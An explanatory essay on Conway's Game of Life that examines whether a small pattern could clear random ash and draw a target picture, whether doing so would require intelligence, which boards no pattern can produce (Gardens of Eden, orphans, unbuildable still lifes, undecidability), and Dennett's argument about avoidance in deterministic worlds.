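acw's challenge would test whether a shield works, and a computer could run it today for moderate values of *N*. To test clearing, a script could supply the gliders, as itaibn's did, so that nobody would have to build a complete machine first. The ash would need to extend well beyond the target area on all sides, to stop debris from escaping, and the script would have to record every explosion that reached the source. The number to measure is how many cells a method clears, on average, before an accident that would have destroyed the machine.

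Chapman and Greene's constructor covers about 11.7 million cells. If fatal accidents happen at random, a machine of that size has at least an even chance of clearing enough space for a copy only if they occur less than about once per 17 million cells. The constructor has no cleaning equipment and can't copy its own program, so a real replicator would probably be larger. For a replicator a million cells wide, the limit would be about one accident per 1.4 trillion cells.

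The experiments so far are much too small to show whether any method can reach these figures. A tunnel of 10,000 cells opens up perhaps 50,000 cells, and tunnels are the easier problem. If a method did reach them, the rest would be a very large engineering project using mostly familiar parts. A failure would rule out only the method tested, since someone could try an unlimited number of sparks and salvos. Proving that the answer is no would require covering every possible pattern, and a commenter in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* did not even know of a proof that an impenetrable wall is impossible.

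## Would a pattern that steers the board have to be intelligent?

Greene's proposed cleaner tests one cell at a time and starts again whenever something goes wrong. Few people would call it intelligent, even if copies of it cleared the board and drew the smiley face. Flint suspected, however, that any pattern that eventually controls a region much larger than itself does so by perception, cognition and action that we would recognize as those of an AI. This is his AI hypothesis.

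The hypothesis covers physics in general, but Flint counts only patterns that can arrange matter into an arbitrary simple shape, such as a giant smiley face. This excludes a supernova, which would otherwise look like a counterexample because it rearranges a region far larger than the star. In Life, it excludes the simple patterns that fill empty space as fast as possible, because they always fill it with the same thing. The shape has to be simple because the small pattern must contain the instructions for it.

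One machine draws one picture, so "arbitrary" presumably means that a small change to the machine would make it draw a different one. This property is close to Krakovna and Kumar's retargetability. It doesn't require much intelligence by itself, since an office printer can print any picture. If steering a Life board takes intelligence, the reason must be the random surroundings.

### Influence instead of intelligence

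Flint also suggests defining AI by its influence, as an initially small pattern whose starting configuration significantly affects the eventual shape of a much larger region. Measures of intelligence usually take an agent's observations and actions as given, but those aren't defined in advance for a pattern in Life. Influence can be defined for any pattern, although measuring it may require running the board.

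The definition needs a strict reading of "affects". One extra live cell in a soup can change the ash for some distance around, but nobody could use it to choose what the ash looks like. A better test would vary the random surroundings and the picture stored in the machine separately. The final picture should stay the same when only the surroundings change, but should change to match the stored picture.

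Even on this reading, the definition departs from ordinary usage by excluding some intelligent systems and apparently including some things that people don't usually call intelligent. One commenter on Flint's essay noted that somebody could build a very smart system that doesn't want to affect the future much. The definition would exclude such a system, for example an intelligent program running on Rendell's Turing machine that never touched anything but its tape. Another commenter pointed out that trees and bacteria started small and radically reshaped the Earth, and asked whether they count as having AI-like perception and cognition.

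Flint accepted the comparison. He thought that trees and bacteria do start small and grow in impact, and that only the distance between planets and the presence of more powerful "world-reshapers" such as humans hold them back. He saw no difference in kind between them, humans and future AIs, but he did see one between all of these and things that don't spread, such as armchairs, Mars rovers and the self-driving cars of the time. He was also happy to call a robot an AI if it could gather resources and reproduce as well as a bacterium.

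He had almost called his claim the "life hypothesis", with "life-like" instead of "AI-like", though he worried that this version might be too vague or even circular. The commenter replied that this nonstandard use of "AI" would cause confusion.

Whether to call a bacterium-like robot an AI is a question about words. But the life hypothesis is a much weaker claim, because a machine no smarter than a bacterium could satisfy it. Flint also believes that all patterns of this kind have something in common that we could describe at the level of physics. That is a factual claim, but nobody has yet proposed such a description in enough detail to test it.

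### One routine for the whole board

The strongest objection came from itaibn. Random ash looks statistically the same everywhere, so a strategy that clears it in one place should work across the whole board. Finding that strategy might take a great deal of intelligence, but the designer could do that in advance and build the result into the starting pattern. The pattern would need computer-like parts to track its position and how much it had cleared, but nothing resembling an AI. If the rule makes ash impossible to clear, making the pattern intelligent wouldn't help.

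itaibn distinguishes a machine's inner intelligence, which shows in how it responds to new situations, from its outer intelligence, the ingenuity that went into designing it. Flint's hypothesis concerns inner intelligence. Steering a Life board might require a lot of outer intelligence and very little of the inner kind. Another commenter proposed a wall of moving patterns that sweeps across the board, with crude replicators behind it to draw the face.

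Whether Greene's cleaner fits the hypothesis depends on what "recognizably" means. The cleaner checks whether an "all clear" glider comes back and uses the result to choose between moving on and starting again. If that is enough for perception, cognition and action, the cleaner fits the hypothesis, but a thermostat would qualify too. Callahan's method for clearing widely spaced blocks doesn't sense anything. If a similar method worked on ordinary ash, it would refute the hypothesis on any reading. Whether clearing ash requires feedback is therefore a factual question that the glider experiments could help to answer.

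Flint replied that matter is spread roughly evenly through our universe too, yet a small device that eventually rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. He asked why Life would be different, and suggested that one reason might be that energy isn't conserved in Life, so a machine can act without first collecting resources. itaibn answered that our universe is uniform only on the largest scales. At intermediate scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with such variety. A soup in Life produces small debris and is uniform at large scales, with little structure in between. itaibn expected that even our universe might need less than human intelligence to control, if life is rare in it.

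Flint added that if unintelligent machines could steer the future, he would rather study them than AI, since he was interested in intelligence because of its influence. On itaibn's view, influence and intelligence are harder to separate, because such a machine matters only if something is likely to produce it. If designing the machine takes great ingenuity, whatever produces it must be intelligent, at least if we count natural selection as a kind of designer.

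### Surroundings that would require learning

An intelligent machine would have no advantage in fast-changing chaos either. One commenter observed that by the time an AI had worked out what to do, the situation would be different. The AI could usefully think only about Life in general, which its designer could have done beforehand. Another commenter objected that, as with the proposed radar, a warning would arrive no sooner than the glider itself. Flint replied that signals in our brains are far slower than light, yet we learn about the world by measuring large numbers of photons. But this works because most things we look at stay put for a while. Intelligence inside the machine is useful when its surroundings contain something that the designer couldn't know and that lasts long enough for the machine to discover.

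A commenter suggested creating such surroundings by drawing the starting board from the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to boards with simpler descriptions. Roughly, we would feed random bits to a computer as its program and use the output to fill the board. A board that a 300-bit program can produce has a probability of at least 1/2³⁰⁰, compared with about 1/2^(10⁶⁰) in an ordinary soup. The board might be a lattice of eaters or a vast spiral of guns. A clearing routine designed for ash could fail on either, but a machine that detected the regularity could predict what came next and adapt its method.

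A fixed routine might still meet the lower of Flint's two standards on such boards. Some very short programs leave the board empty, and others copy their remaining random bits onto it, which makes an ordinary soup. Depending on the computer, these two cases alone could account for more than 1% of boards. To reach 99%, the machine would have to handle many other kinds of board and detect which kind it was on.

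Rival machines would give a pattern another reason to be intelligent, although we shouldn't expect any on a random board of Flint's size. itaibn doubted that the control question would be a good way to define intelligence even with rivals. In chess, a player rated 2,300 scores about 85% on average against one rated 2,000. If the surroundings already contain players rated 2,000, requiring control of the board accounts for only the last 300 points of the winner's skill. The winner might also be worse at nearly everything else, having won, for example, with a built-in salvo of gliders, found by brute-force search, that happens to break through the rival's defences. Flint asked why we should then call the loser more intelligent. itaibn's answer is that winning one kind of conflict is a narrow skill. This disagreement is mostly about what "intelligent" means.

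A designer who didn't know the rule couldn't rely on an AI made of cells to learn it, because the AI's circuits would have to work under that rule before it could learn anything. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, two-state rules in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and its number of live neighbours. The designer could divide the corner into that many patches and put a machine for a different rule in each. Under any one rule, the other machines would turn into debris or something more destructive, and many rules may not allow any control at all. But if the right machine could survive its neighbours, the designer could handle the unknown rule by using a larger corner, without making any machine more intelligent.

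### Does control require a model?

Several theorems connect controlling a system with having a model of it. If one of them applied to Life, it might show that a successful machine must have a model, which is at least part of intelligence. In the best known, from 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) objects that the proof covers only good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem shows only that a regulator's actions must be a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could prescribe the same action every time. Life is deterministic anyway, so this reveals nothing about a machine's intelligence.

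The internal model principle in control theory is more precise. For linear systems, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle's assumptions. Virgo and colleagues note that this version requires the controller to observe the whole system it controls. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, adds that nonlinear systems have no complete equivalent. Life meets neither condition, because its rule isn't linear and a machine can't observe distant ash.

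Virgo and colleagues' own theorem fits Life much better, since it concerns deterministic systems that change in steps. An observer picks an agent with states *x*, an environment with states *y*, and a set *G* of pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if *G* contains a non-empty set *R* such that every pair in *R* leads to another pair in *R*. The observer can then attribute to the agent, in state *x*, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

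*ψ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}.

They prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the agent senses. We can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment.

Any fixed square of cells on a Life board can be the agent. Its outermost cells are its output, and the cells just outside are its input. Suppose the square contains a block with a margin of dead cells, *G* contains the boards on which the block is intact, and *R* contains those on which nothing will ever disturb it. An observer can then say that the block "believes" it is safe. But the block has only one state in *R*, so this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues make the same point about a doorstop, and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each new clue. The theorem applies to both a machine that fires gliders blindly and an AI, so it doesn't support Flint's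 hypothesis.

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove something stronger about agents that can pursue many goals. Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Suppose an agent can handle any goal with up to *n* successive subgoals, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − *δ* times the best possible. Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate *P̂* with

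|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For example, if *P* is 0.5, *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0, the estimate is within about 0.07.

In the proof, the agent must repeat the action many times in the same state. Its first move determines whether it needs a particular result to follow at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and this choice shows which it treats as more likely. The value of *k* at which the agent switches gives the estimate of the result's probability.

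Richens and colleagues assume that the environment is finite, that its rule never changes, that the agent sees the whole environment, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Flint's board meets the first two conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the condition that the agent sees everything and extends the result to agents that act partly at random, but still assumes that every state can be reached from every other. Life doesn't meet this last condition, because no action can bring back a Garden of Eden. The proof relies on the agent returning to the same state repeatedly, which may be impossible on a Life board.

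The theorem also concerns agents that accept many different goals, so it doesn't cover a machine that only draws one smiley face. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step needs no model. If all the theorem's conditions held in a fully visible deterministic world, every *P* would be 0 or 1, so the error would be zero and the agent's behaviour would encode the rule exactly. But the designer of a Life machine already knows the rule and could have built the model in, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

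An earlier result by Richens and Everitt is more relevant to structured boards. They showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changed environments must have learned a causal model of its world. A pattern moving through uniform ash doesn't need to adapt in this way, since one patch is statistically like another.

Ruffini treats the world *W* and the regulator *R* as two interacting programs, and measures regulation by how much simpler *R* makes the result. If *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces something, the improvement is

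Δ = *K*(result without *R*) − *K*(result with *R*).

*M* is the information that *W* and *R* share, measured as the number of bits we save by describing them together rather than separately. Given the result, the probability of any particular pair is at most a constant times 2^(*M* − Δ), so a large improvement is very unlikely when *W* and *R* share little information.

On Flint's board, the ash would contain about 6.5 × 10⁵⁷ objects in random places, so describing it would take more than 10⁵⁷ bits. A smiley face takes very few, so Δ would exceed 10⁵⁷. The corner has only 10⁴⁰ cells, which limits *M* to about 10⁴⁰ bits. The formula then seems to make success almost impossible, but Ruffini's probabilities favour simple worlds, much as the Solomonoff prior does, so the likeliest explanation of a tidy board is that it started tidy. That explanation isn't available for Flint's board, which is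 random by construction. The designer never sees the random region, so the only information the machine can share with it is what is true of nearly all such boards, namely the rule and the usual mix of ash. A successful machine would therefore greatly simplify the board while containing almost no information specific to it.

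## Which outcomes can no pattern bring about?

Flint's smiley face is only one possible target board. For nearly all the others, we can prove that no machine in the corner could produce them.

### Counting the reachable boards

The corner has 10⁴⁰ cells, so there are 2^(10⁴⁰) ways to fill it. If we fix the random region and the number of steps, each of these leads to exactly one final board. The whole board has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states, so the share that the corner can produce is at most

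2^(10⁴⁰) / 2^(10⁶⁰) = 2^(10⁴⁰ − 10⁶⁰).

Flint noticed this problem, so he asked only for a board close to the target, and only for targets with a fairly short description. Closeness alone is not enough. If up to 1% of the cells may be wrong, each final board is close enough to about 2^(0.08 × 10⁶⁰) targets, and all the final boards together still cover a vanishing share of the 2^(10⁶⁰) possible targets.

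The short description matters more. Fewer than 2ᵏ targets have a description shorter than *k* bits, so counting can't rule out targets whose descriptions are much shorter than 10⁴⁰ bits. If the target is a black-and-white picture made of square pixels 10¹⁰ cells wide, the board has 10⁴⁰ pixels, and there are as many pictures as ways to fill the corner. With smaller pixels, most pictures are impossible, even if each pixel only has to look roughly black or white. A smiley face can be described in a few thousand bits, far fewer than 10⁴⁰.

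### Boards with no predecessor

The counting limit depends on the size of the corner. Even someone who controls every cell at the start cannot reach some boards, called Gardens of Eden, because no board leads to them.

Edward Moore and John Myhill proved in the early 1960s that a cellular automaton has Gardens of Eden exactly when it has two different finite patterns with the same successor. Beer (2022) calls such patterns twins in *Cultivating the Garden of Eden*. Life has twins. In Gardner's example, one is an empty five-by-five square and the other is the same square with a single live cell in the centre. Replacing either one with the other anywhere on a board doesn't affect the next step.

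To see why this implies a Garden of Eden, divide a large square into *n*² blocks of five by five cells. Each block can be filled in 2²⁵ ways, but two of them have the same effect, so the large square has at most (2²⁵ − 1)^(*n*²) different successors. It determines the next state of all its cells except those in the outermost layer. The cells inside that layer form a square with sides of 5*n* − 2, which has 2^((5*n* − 2)²) possible patterns. Some of these patterns must have no predecessor if

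(2²⁵ − 1)^(*n*²) < 2^((5*n* − 2)²).

Each pair of twins reduces the number of successors by only about 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per block. But the number of blocks grows with *n*², while the outermost layer has only 20*n* − 4 cells. The total reduction in bits therefore exceeds the number of cells in that layer once *n* reaches about 465 million, so some pattern in a square about 2.3 billion cells wide must have no predecessor.

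Much smaller ones exist. Enthusiasts call a finite patch of live and dead cells with no predecessor an orphan, and any board that contains an orphan is a Garden of Eden. LifeWiki's *Garden of Eden* lists these records:

| Record | Size | Found by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 33 by 9 cells, 226 live | Roger Banks and others | 1971 |
| Fewest live cells | 45 live | Nicolay Beluchenko | 2009 |
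| Smallest rectangle | 12 by 8 cells, 57 live | Steven Eker | April 2016 |
| Fewest cells specified, live or dead | 88 cells, 50 live | Steven Eker | January 2017 |

This is the 12-by-8 orphan:

```
# . . # # . # . . # # #
. # # . . # # . # . # .
# . # . # . . # . # . #
. # # # # . . # # . . #
# . . . # # # . # # # #
# # . # . # . . # . # #
# . # . . # # # . # . #
. # # # # . # . # # # #
```

After a search that took several years, Beer showed that no 7-by-7 square is an orphan. No one knows whether any 8-by-8 or 9-by-9 square is an orphan. Small orphans are rare because most patterns have a huge number of predecessors. A 10-by-10 pattern has an average of 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) predecessors within the surrounding 12-by-12 square.

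On a large board, however, orphans are almost unavoidable. A target chosen at random from all boards of Flint's size would contain, on average, about 3 × 10³³ copies of Eker's 88-cell orphan. Nearly every target is therefore impossible at any step after the start, whatever the corner and the random region contain. Conway made the same point when he warned that "Experience is a bad guide to large configurations" in a 1992 letter, reproduced in *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled*.

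Some outcomes that no pattern can produce exactly can still be approximated. In a minimal orphan, one that stops being an orphan if we leave any cell unspecified, changing any single cell gives a pattern that has a predecessor. *Conway's Gradient of Life* (2020) shows how much easier an approximate target can be. Good algorithms took ten minutes to find an exact predecessor for even a ten-by-ten board, and an exact search would be hopeless for a board of 239 by 200 cells. But if we replace Life's rule with a smooth approximation, we can adjust a starting board little by little until its successor is close to a chosen image. This method produced a board that turns into a recognizable portrait of Conway after one step. Making the portrait was far easier than Flint's task, though, because the program could set every cell and the target was only one step away.

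### Patterns that can occur only early

A target pattern can appear at step 10⁶⁰ only if it has ancestors going back 10⁶⁰ generations. In 1972 Conway offered $50 for a pattern that had a predecessor but no ancestor two generations back. An enthusiast called mtve found one in 2016, along with patterns whose ancestry goes back exactly two and three generations. In 2022 Salo and Törmä proved that for every number n, there is a pattern whose ancestry goes back exactly n generations.

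Their proof uses this tile, which Salo and Törmä call *köynnös*, Finnish for "vine":

```
# # # . . .
. # . # # #
. . . . # .
```

If the tile repeats in every direction, each live cell has three live neighbours and each dead cell has four, so the board never changes. Salo and Törmä proved with the help of a computer that this board's only predecessor is itself. They also proved that if a finite number of its cells are changed, the changes never disappear, and they spread left and right by one column per step.

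A pattern with exactly *n* generations of ancestors can be made by changing one cell of a suitable background pattern, running Life for *n* steps and cutting out a large rectangle around the damage. For *n* = 28, the rectangle is 397 cells wide and 503 high. The undamaged border forces any predecessor to have a similar border, and at each step back, the damage must be one column narrower on each side. After *n* steps back, the damage is at most one column wide, so an ancestor one step earlier would have no damage. That ancestor can't exist, because an undamaged pattern stays undamaged.

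The right starting board can produce such a rectangle at step *n*, but no starting board can produce it later. Flint's deadline therefore rules out every target with an ancestry shorter than 10⁶⁰ generations.

### A still life that cannot be built

A still life is its own predecessor, so it has an unlimited ancestry. Even so, Salo and Törmä found a still life that nothing can build, not even a universal constructor. It contains a patch of a repeating pattern called *kynnös* ("that which is tilled"). The patch is a 22-by-28 rectangle with eight cells missing from each corner. If it appears on a board at any step after the start, it must have been in the same place one step earlier, and therefore at every step back to the start.

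Salo and Törmä used a SAT solver, a program that finds a way to meet a set of logical conditions or proves that there isn't one, to search for a predecessor in which at least one cell of the patch was different. None exists. A glider can destroy the patch, but no collision can restore it, so a still life that contains the patch can't be built from gliders or by any other machinery.

Conway had predicted in his 1992 letter that there might be a "Godlike still-life", one that can exist only if it has always existed. The smallest still life containing Salo and Törmä's patch has 306 live cells. According to LifeWiki's *Unique father problem*, the enthusiast 400spartans has since used other patches to make smaller examples, and reached 154 live cells in April 2025. LifeWiki's *Glider synthesis* implies that the smallest still life that can't be built from gliders has between 23 and 154 live cells.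 There may also be unbuildable still lifes without such a patch. A participant in *Stable patterns which are not glider-constructible* conjectures that some have many different ancestors, none of which can be built.

A designer could place one of these still lifes in Flint's corner at the start, but no machine could make a copy of it elsewhere. The smallest known self-forcing patches specify about 250 cells, so the chance that a given one appears anywhere in the random region is less than one in 100 trillion. A target can therefore be impossible even if it is stable and takes only a few hundred bits to describe.

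Salo and Törmä also used rings of *kynnös* to make patterns with a very long but limited ancestry, an idea they credit to Adam Goucher. Inside the ring, a gun fires a glider every 48 steps into a chain of devices, each of which sends on one glider for every four it receives. The last device's glider eventually hits the ring. With 99 devices, this takes at least 48 × 4⁹⁹ steps, or about 2 × 10⁶¹. The pattern just before the impact fits in a square 500 cells wide. Its ancestry is longer than Flint's deadline requires, but there is still a last step at which it can occur.

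Two targets can also be possible separately but not together. Salo and Törmä proved that for every large enough *n*, there are two *n*-by-*n* patterns that can each appear arbitrarily late, but can't both do so on one board when the gap between them is as small as *n*/15. So a designer can't always determine whether a complicated target is possible by checking each piece separately.

### Questions that no program can always answer

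We can show that a finite patch is an orphan by trying every possible predecessor. There is no general method for answering some other questions about what a cellular automaton can produce.

In the early 1990s the mathematician Jarkko Kari proved that no program can determine, for every two-dimensional cellular automaton, whether its rule has a Garden of Eden. The same is true of whether the rule is reversible, meaning that every board has exactly one predecessor. In one dimension, an algorithm can determine reversibility, according to *Tiling Problem and Undecidability in Cellular Automata*.

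Kari's proof for reversibility relies on the domino problem, which is to decide whether copies of a given set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover the plane so that touching edges match. No program can solve it for every set of tiles. Kari turns each set into the rule of a cellular automaton. Every cell contains one of the tiles, an arrow to a neighbouring cell, and a bit. The tiles and arrows never change. A cell's bit flips if the tiles and arrows around the cell fit together correctly and the cell its arrow points to has a bit of 1. Otherwise, the bit stays the same.

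If the tiles can cover the plane, the automaton isn't reversible, because a correctly tiled board of all 0s and the same board with all 1s both turn into all 0s. If two different boards have the same successor, they must differ in some cell's bit, which is possible only if the cell's surroundings are correct and the next cell's bit differs too. The same applies to every later cell along the arrows. As *2D cellular automata* (2009) explains, Kari's arrows follow a path that visits every cell of arbitrarily large squares. The tiles must then cover these squares correctly, so they can cover the whole plane. The automaton is therefore reversible exactly when the tiles can't cover the plane, and a program that could test for reversibility would solve the domino problem. *Space-filling groups* (2026) extends this argument from the square grid to many other kinds of space.

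Kari's theorem shows only that no single method works for every rule. *Classification of two-dimensional binary cellular automata with respect to surjectivity* (2012) points out that the question may still be solvable for particular classes of rules. The twins already show that Life has Gardens of Eden and isn't reversible. *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life* (2019) proves that a program can determine whether any given board with finitely many live cells is a Garden of Eden. The program only needs to add a border of dead cells four cells thick around the live region and check whether the resulting rectangle is an orphan.

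Whether one board ever leads to another is harder to determine. Salo and Törmä give results for several versions of this question:

| Question about Life | Is there a general method? |
|---|---|
| Does a finite patch have a predecessor? | Yes, by searching all possible predecessors |
| Does one repeating board ever lead to another? | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| Can one finite patch ever lead to another in some surroundings? | Unknown, but the problem is at least PSPACE-hard |
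| Does one board with finitely many live cells ever lead to another on an infinite grid? | No |

The third result relies on Salo and Törmä's method of using *kynnös* rings to run a computation regardless of what surrounds it. The starting patch is a ring with a computer inside, and the target is the same ring with the computer displaying "yes". The target can appear only if the ring stays intact, so determining whether it can appear is as hard as determining whether the computer will display "yes".

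The last row is closely related to the question of whether a pattern ever dies out. If the target is reachable, we can find this out by running Life until it appears, but if it never appears, we may wait forever without learning that it won't. For any reliable set of axioms that a computer can list, there are starting boards and targets for which the target never appears but the axioms can't prove it.

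Brute force could in principle answer Flint's question, because the board and the deadline are finite. A program would have to try every possible corner pattern with every possible state of the random region, which comes to 2^(10⁶⁰) runs. But a designer doesn't need to search all the corner patterns if they can build a machine whose behaviour they understand.

### Is the smiley face out of reach?

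None of these limits rules out the smiley face. A face drawn in blocks on an empty background would be a still life, so it would be its own predecessor and have ancestors any number of steps back. Gliders can easily make blocks. The picture also has a short description, and Flint allows some errors. The limits would matter only if he asked for an exact copy of a complicated board, or for a picture that included a pattern that can't be built.

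The merging of histories, which gives Life its Gardens of Eden, even helps the designer, because clearing ash depends on it too.

Whether a machine can clear ash reliably depends on how random boards behave, and mathematicians have proved very little about that. Salo and Törmä write that they "can say essentially nothing" about typical starting boards. They couldn't even rule out that every finite pattern can be extended into a larger one that guarantees a particular cell will be dead from some step onwards, whatever the rest of the board contains. They strongly suspect this is false.

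## Can a pattern avoid anything in a deterministic world?

A Life board has only one future, even if it contains a machine built to protect itself. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used Life to argue that this does not make everything that happens to the machine inevitable.

Dennett was a compatibilist, meaning he thought free will can exist even if determinism is true. He defined determinism as the thesis that at any instant there is exactly one physically possible future. He had already defended compatibilism in *Elbow Room* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* cites that book as an example of the once common view that the arguments against compatibilism rest on a fairly obvious mistake. In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett says the mistake is to assume that determinism makes everything inevitable.

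### Three ways to describe a board

Dennett's argument builds on the idea in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) that we can describe the same board at three levels. At the physical level there are only cells, which never move, and we can predict their next states with certainty from the rule. At the design level there are objects such as gliders and eaters, which move and collide. At the intentional level there are agents, which have beliefs and goals.

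Predicting at the higher levels takes much less computation but is less reliable. At the level of cells, we would have to apply the rule 4,000 times to find where a glider will be after 4,000 steps. At the design level we just divide by four, which puts the glider 1,000 cells further along its diagonal. This will be wrong if we have overlooked a block in its path, so predictions at this level need a condition such as "provided nothing encroaches".

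Dennett's example for the intentional level is a Life computer that plays chess against itself. Predicting its next move from the cells would mean calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who treats the computer as a player trying to win can predict the move just by finding White's best one. This prediction will fail if the program plays badly or if debris wrecks the computer during the game.

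For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every dot. For instance, we can describe a slightly spoiled picture of five black bars as "five bars, except for these dots". By this test alone, the physical-level description of Life is hard to shorten, because the starting board and the rule completely describe everything that follows. The higher levels mostly save work. Dennett allows for this too, since he thinks a simple pattern with many exceptions can be as useful as a complicated one with few.

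### From avoiding to "evitability"

Enthusiasts who build machines in Life think mostly at the design level, and they put a lot of effort into protecting their machines from gliders and debris. Dennett concludes that some of these machines avoid harm. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, sets out his argument in full. In outline, it runs:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harms.
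2. Whatever something avoids is avoidable.
3. "Inevitable" means unavoidable, so not everything in those worlds is inevitable.
4. Therefore, determinism does not imply inevitability.

In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason, Dennett contrasts determinism with fatalism, the idea that something will happen no matter what you do. If determinism is true, what happens still depends on what you do. He thinks determinism even helps us avoid things, because we can prepare only for what we can predict. A machine in Life could dodge a glider only because gliders follow predictable paths. Dennett also argues that natural selection has produced better and better avoiders, a claim that *Does Determinism imply Inevitability?* (2023) defends.

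### A machine that dodges

Suppose a machine stores a number as the position of a block, as in Conway's design for a computer. Two gliders are traveling toward the block along the same lane, 3,000 steps apart. An outpost stands on the lane, 100 cells before the block. The first glider destroys the outpost, and the collision sends out a new glider as a warning.

Reflectors steer the warning 10 cells to one side, 100 cells parallel to the lane and 10 cells back, which takes 480 steps. The following glider needs 3,400 steps after the collision to reach the block. The machine then has 2,920 steps, less any delay at the reflectors, to fire gliders that push the block off the lane so that the following glider flies past.

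The gap between the two gliders is essential, because the warning can't overtake the glider that set it off.

Suppose another machine is the same but lacks one reflector. The warning flies off in the wrong direction, the block stays where it is, and the following glider hits it. Both boards are deterministic, but at the design level it seems natural to say that only the complete machine avoided a collision.

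### What would have happened otherwise

On the complete machine's board, the block doesn't stay, but we also want to say that the glider would have hit the block if it had stayed. In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Taylor and Dennett (2010) interpret such claims using a set *X* of worlds similar to the actual one. "If *A* had happened, *B* would have happened" is true if *B* happens in every world in *X* in which *A* happens. *X* should include worlds with and without *A*, and with and without *B*, but otherwise stay as close as possible to the actual world.

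In Life, the worlds can be different starting boards, much like Krakovna and Kumar's contexts, and a computer can run each one:

| Starting board | Does the block move? | Does a glider hit it? |
|---|---|---|
| The actual one | Yes | No |
| One reflector missing | No | Yes |
| Following glider missing | Yes | No |
| Reflector and following glider both missing | No | No |

If *X* contains only the first three boards, the claim is true, because the glider hits the block on the only board where the block stays. Adding the last board makes the claim false. Taylor and Dennett would presumably exclude that board, since it changes more than it needs to. They accept that similarity is vague, and think this vagueness is part of how we reason about such claims. So the rule of Life determines what happens on each board, but someone still has to choose which boards to include in *X*.

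Taylor and Dennett treat "could" in a similar way. The glider could have hit the block if it does so on at least one board in *X*. They apply this to an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. *X* shouldn't include worlds in which a very poor golfer has had years of lessons, but they see no good reason to restrict it to worlds identical to ours just before the putt. If *X* were that narrow, nothing in a deterministic world could have gone differently.

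### Did the machine prevent anything?

Dennett has an imaginary critic called Conrad raise an obvious objection. Conrad says that real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen. The starting board already determined that the block would move, so the collision was never going to happen.

Dennett replies that when someone dodges a baseball, the ball was "never really going to" hit them, because its approach caused them to dodge. This seems a fair account of how we use the word "avoid". Randomness wouldn't satisfy Conrad either, since even on a board with random flips, whatever is going to happen will happen.

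Steward is willing to grant that the machine avoids something, but denies that Dennett's conclusion follows. Incompatibilists, who think that determinism rules out free will, claim only that whatever *does* happen is inevitable. In our example, that is the glider flying past the block, so pointing to a collision that didn't happen doesn't refute them.

Dennett needs the further claim that the collision could have happened, which is true only if *X* includes boards that differ from the actual one. Steward argues that "inevitable" must then have two senses as well. The glider's escape past the block was inevitable if we consider only the exact starting board, but not if we consider similar boards. Dennett's appeal to the origin of the word doesn't remove the narrower sense. Steward points out that "impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able", yet we apply it to events that nobody is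 trying to bring about.

Fischer (2003) agrees with Dennett that people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world, but explains why the narrower sense matters. When we decide, we imagine several paths leading from the actual past under the actual laws of nature. A benefit on one of those paths is relevant only if we can "get there from here", and from any given Life board there is only one path.

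Dennett answers, in a passage Fischer quotes, that no serious investigator of possibility asks whether the same event would recur in exactly the same circumstances. This is true of engineering in Life, where running the same board again gives no new information about a machine's reliability. But someone making a decision wants to know what they can do in their actual situation, so Dennett's answer doesn't fully address Fischer's point.

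Steward also rejects the account of "could". She takes Austin's remark to mean that he had an ability, on that day and in those conditions, that made success likely, and not to be about similar worlds. Similar worlds can show what he would or might have done, but not what he could have done. She concludes that our world contains alternative possibilities and Life may not, so we would need a very good reason to believe that our world is deterministic. Her account is harder to apply to the dodging machine, whose ability to move the block seems to be only what its cells would do on various boards.

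Jerry Fodor objected to the idea that such things are agents. In his review for the London Review of Books, *Why would Mother Nature bother?*, he accuses Dennett of "bait and switch". He reads Dennett as saying that something counts as an agent if treating it as one helps us predict its behaviour. Fodor thinks that being an agent depends instead on how one's actions are caused. A compatibilist could reply that the machine's behaviour does have a suitable cause, because the block moves when the warning arrives and stays put otherwise. But Fodor would still ask whether the machine wants to protect the block, and nothing in the example suggests that it does.

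### Power over the past

The best-known argument for incompatibilism is the Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do. Neither is up to us, so what we do isn't up to us either. Similarly, the dodging machine has no control over the starting board or the rule.

*Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument* (Gustafsson, 2020) examines Taylor and Dennett's attack on one step of that argument: if you have the power to cause *A*, and *A* guarantees *B*, then you have the power to cause *B*. By their definition, you have the power to cause *A* if, in some group of similar worlds, *A* happens only when you take a certain action.

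The step fails, for example, when *A* is "the block survives" and *B* is "at least one cell on the board is live". *A* guarantees *B*. On the first two boards in the table, the block survives only if the machine pushes it, so the machine has the power to cause *A*. But some cells are live whether or not the machine pushes it, so the machine doesn't have the power to cause *B* by pushing.

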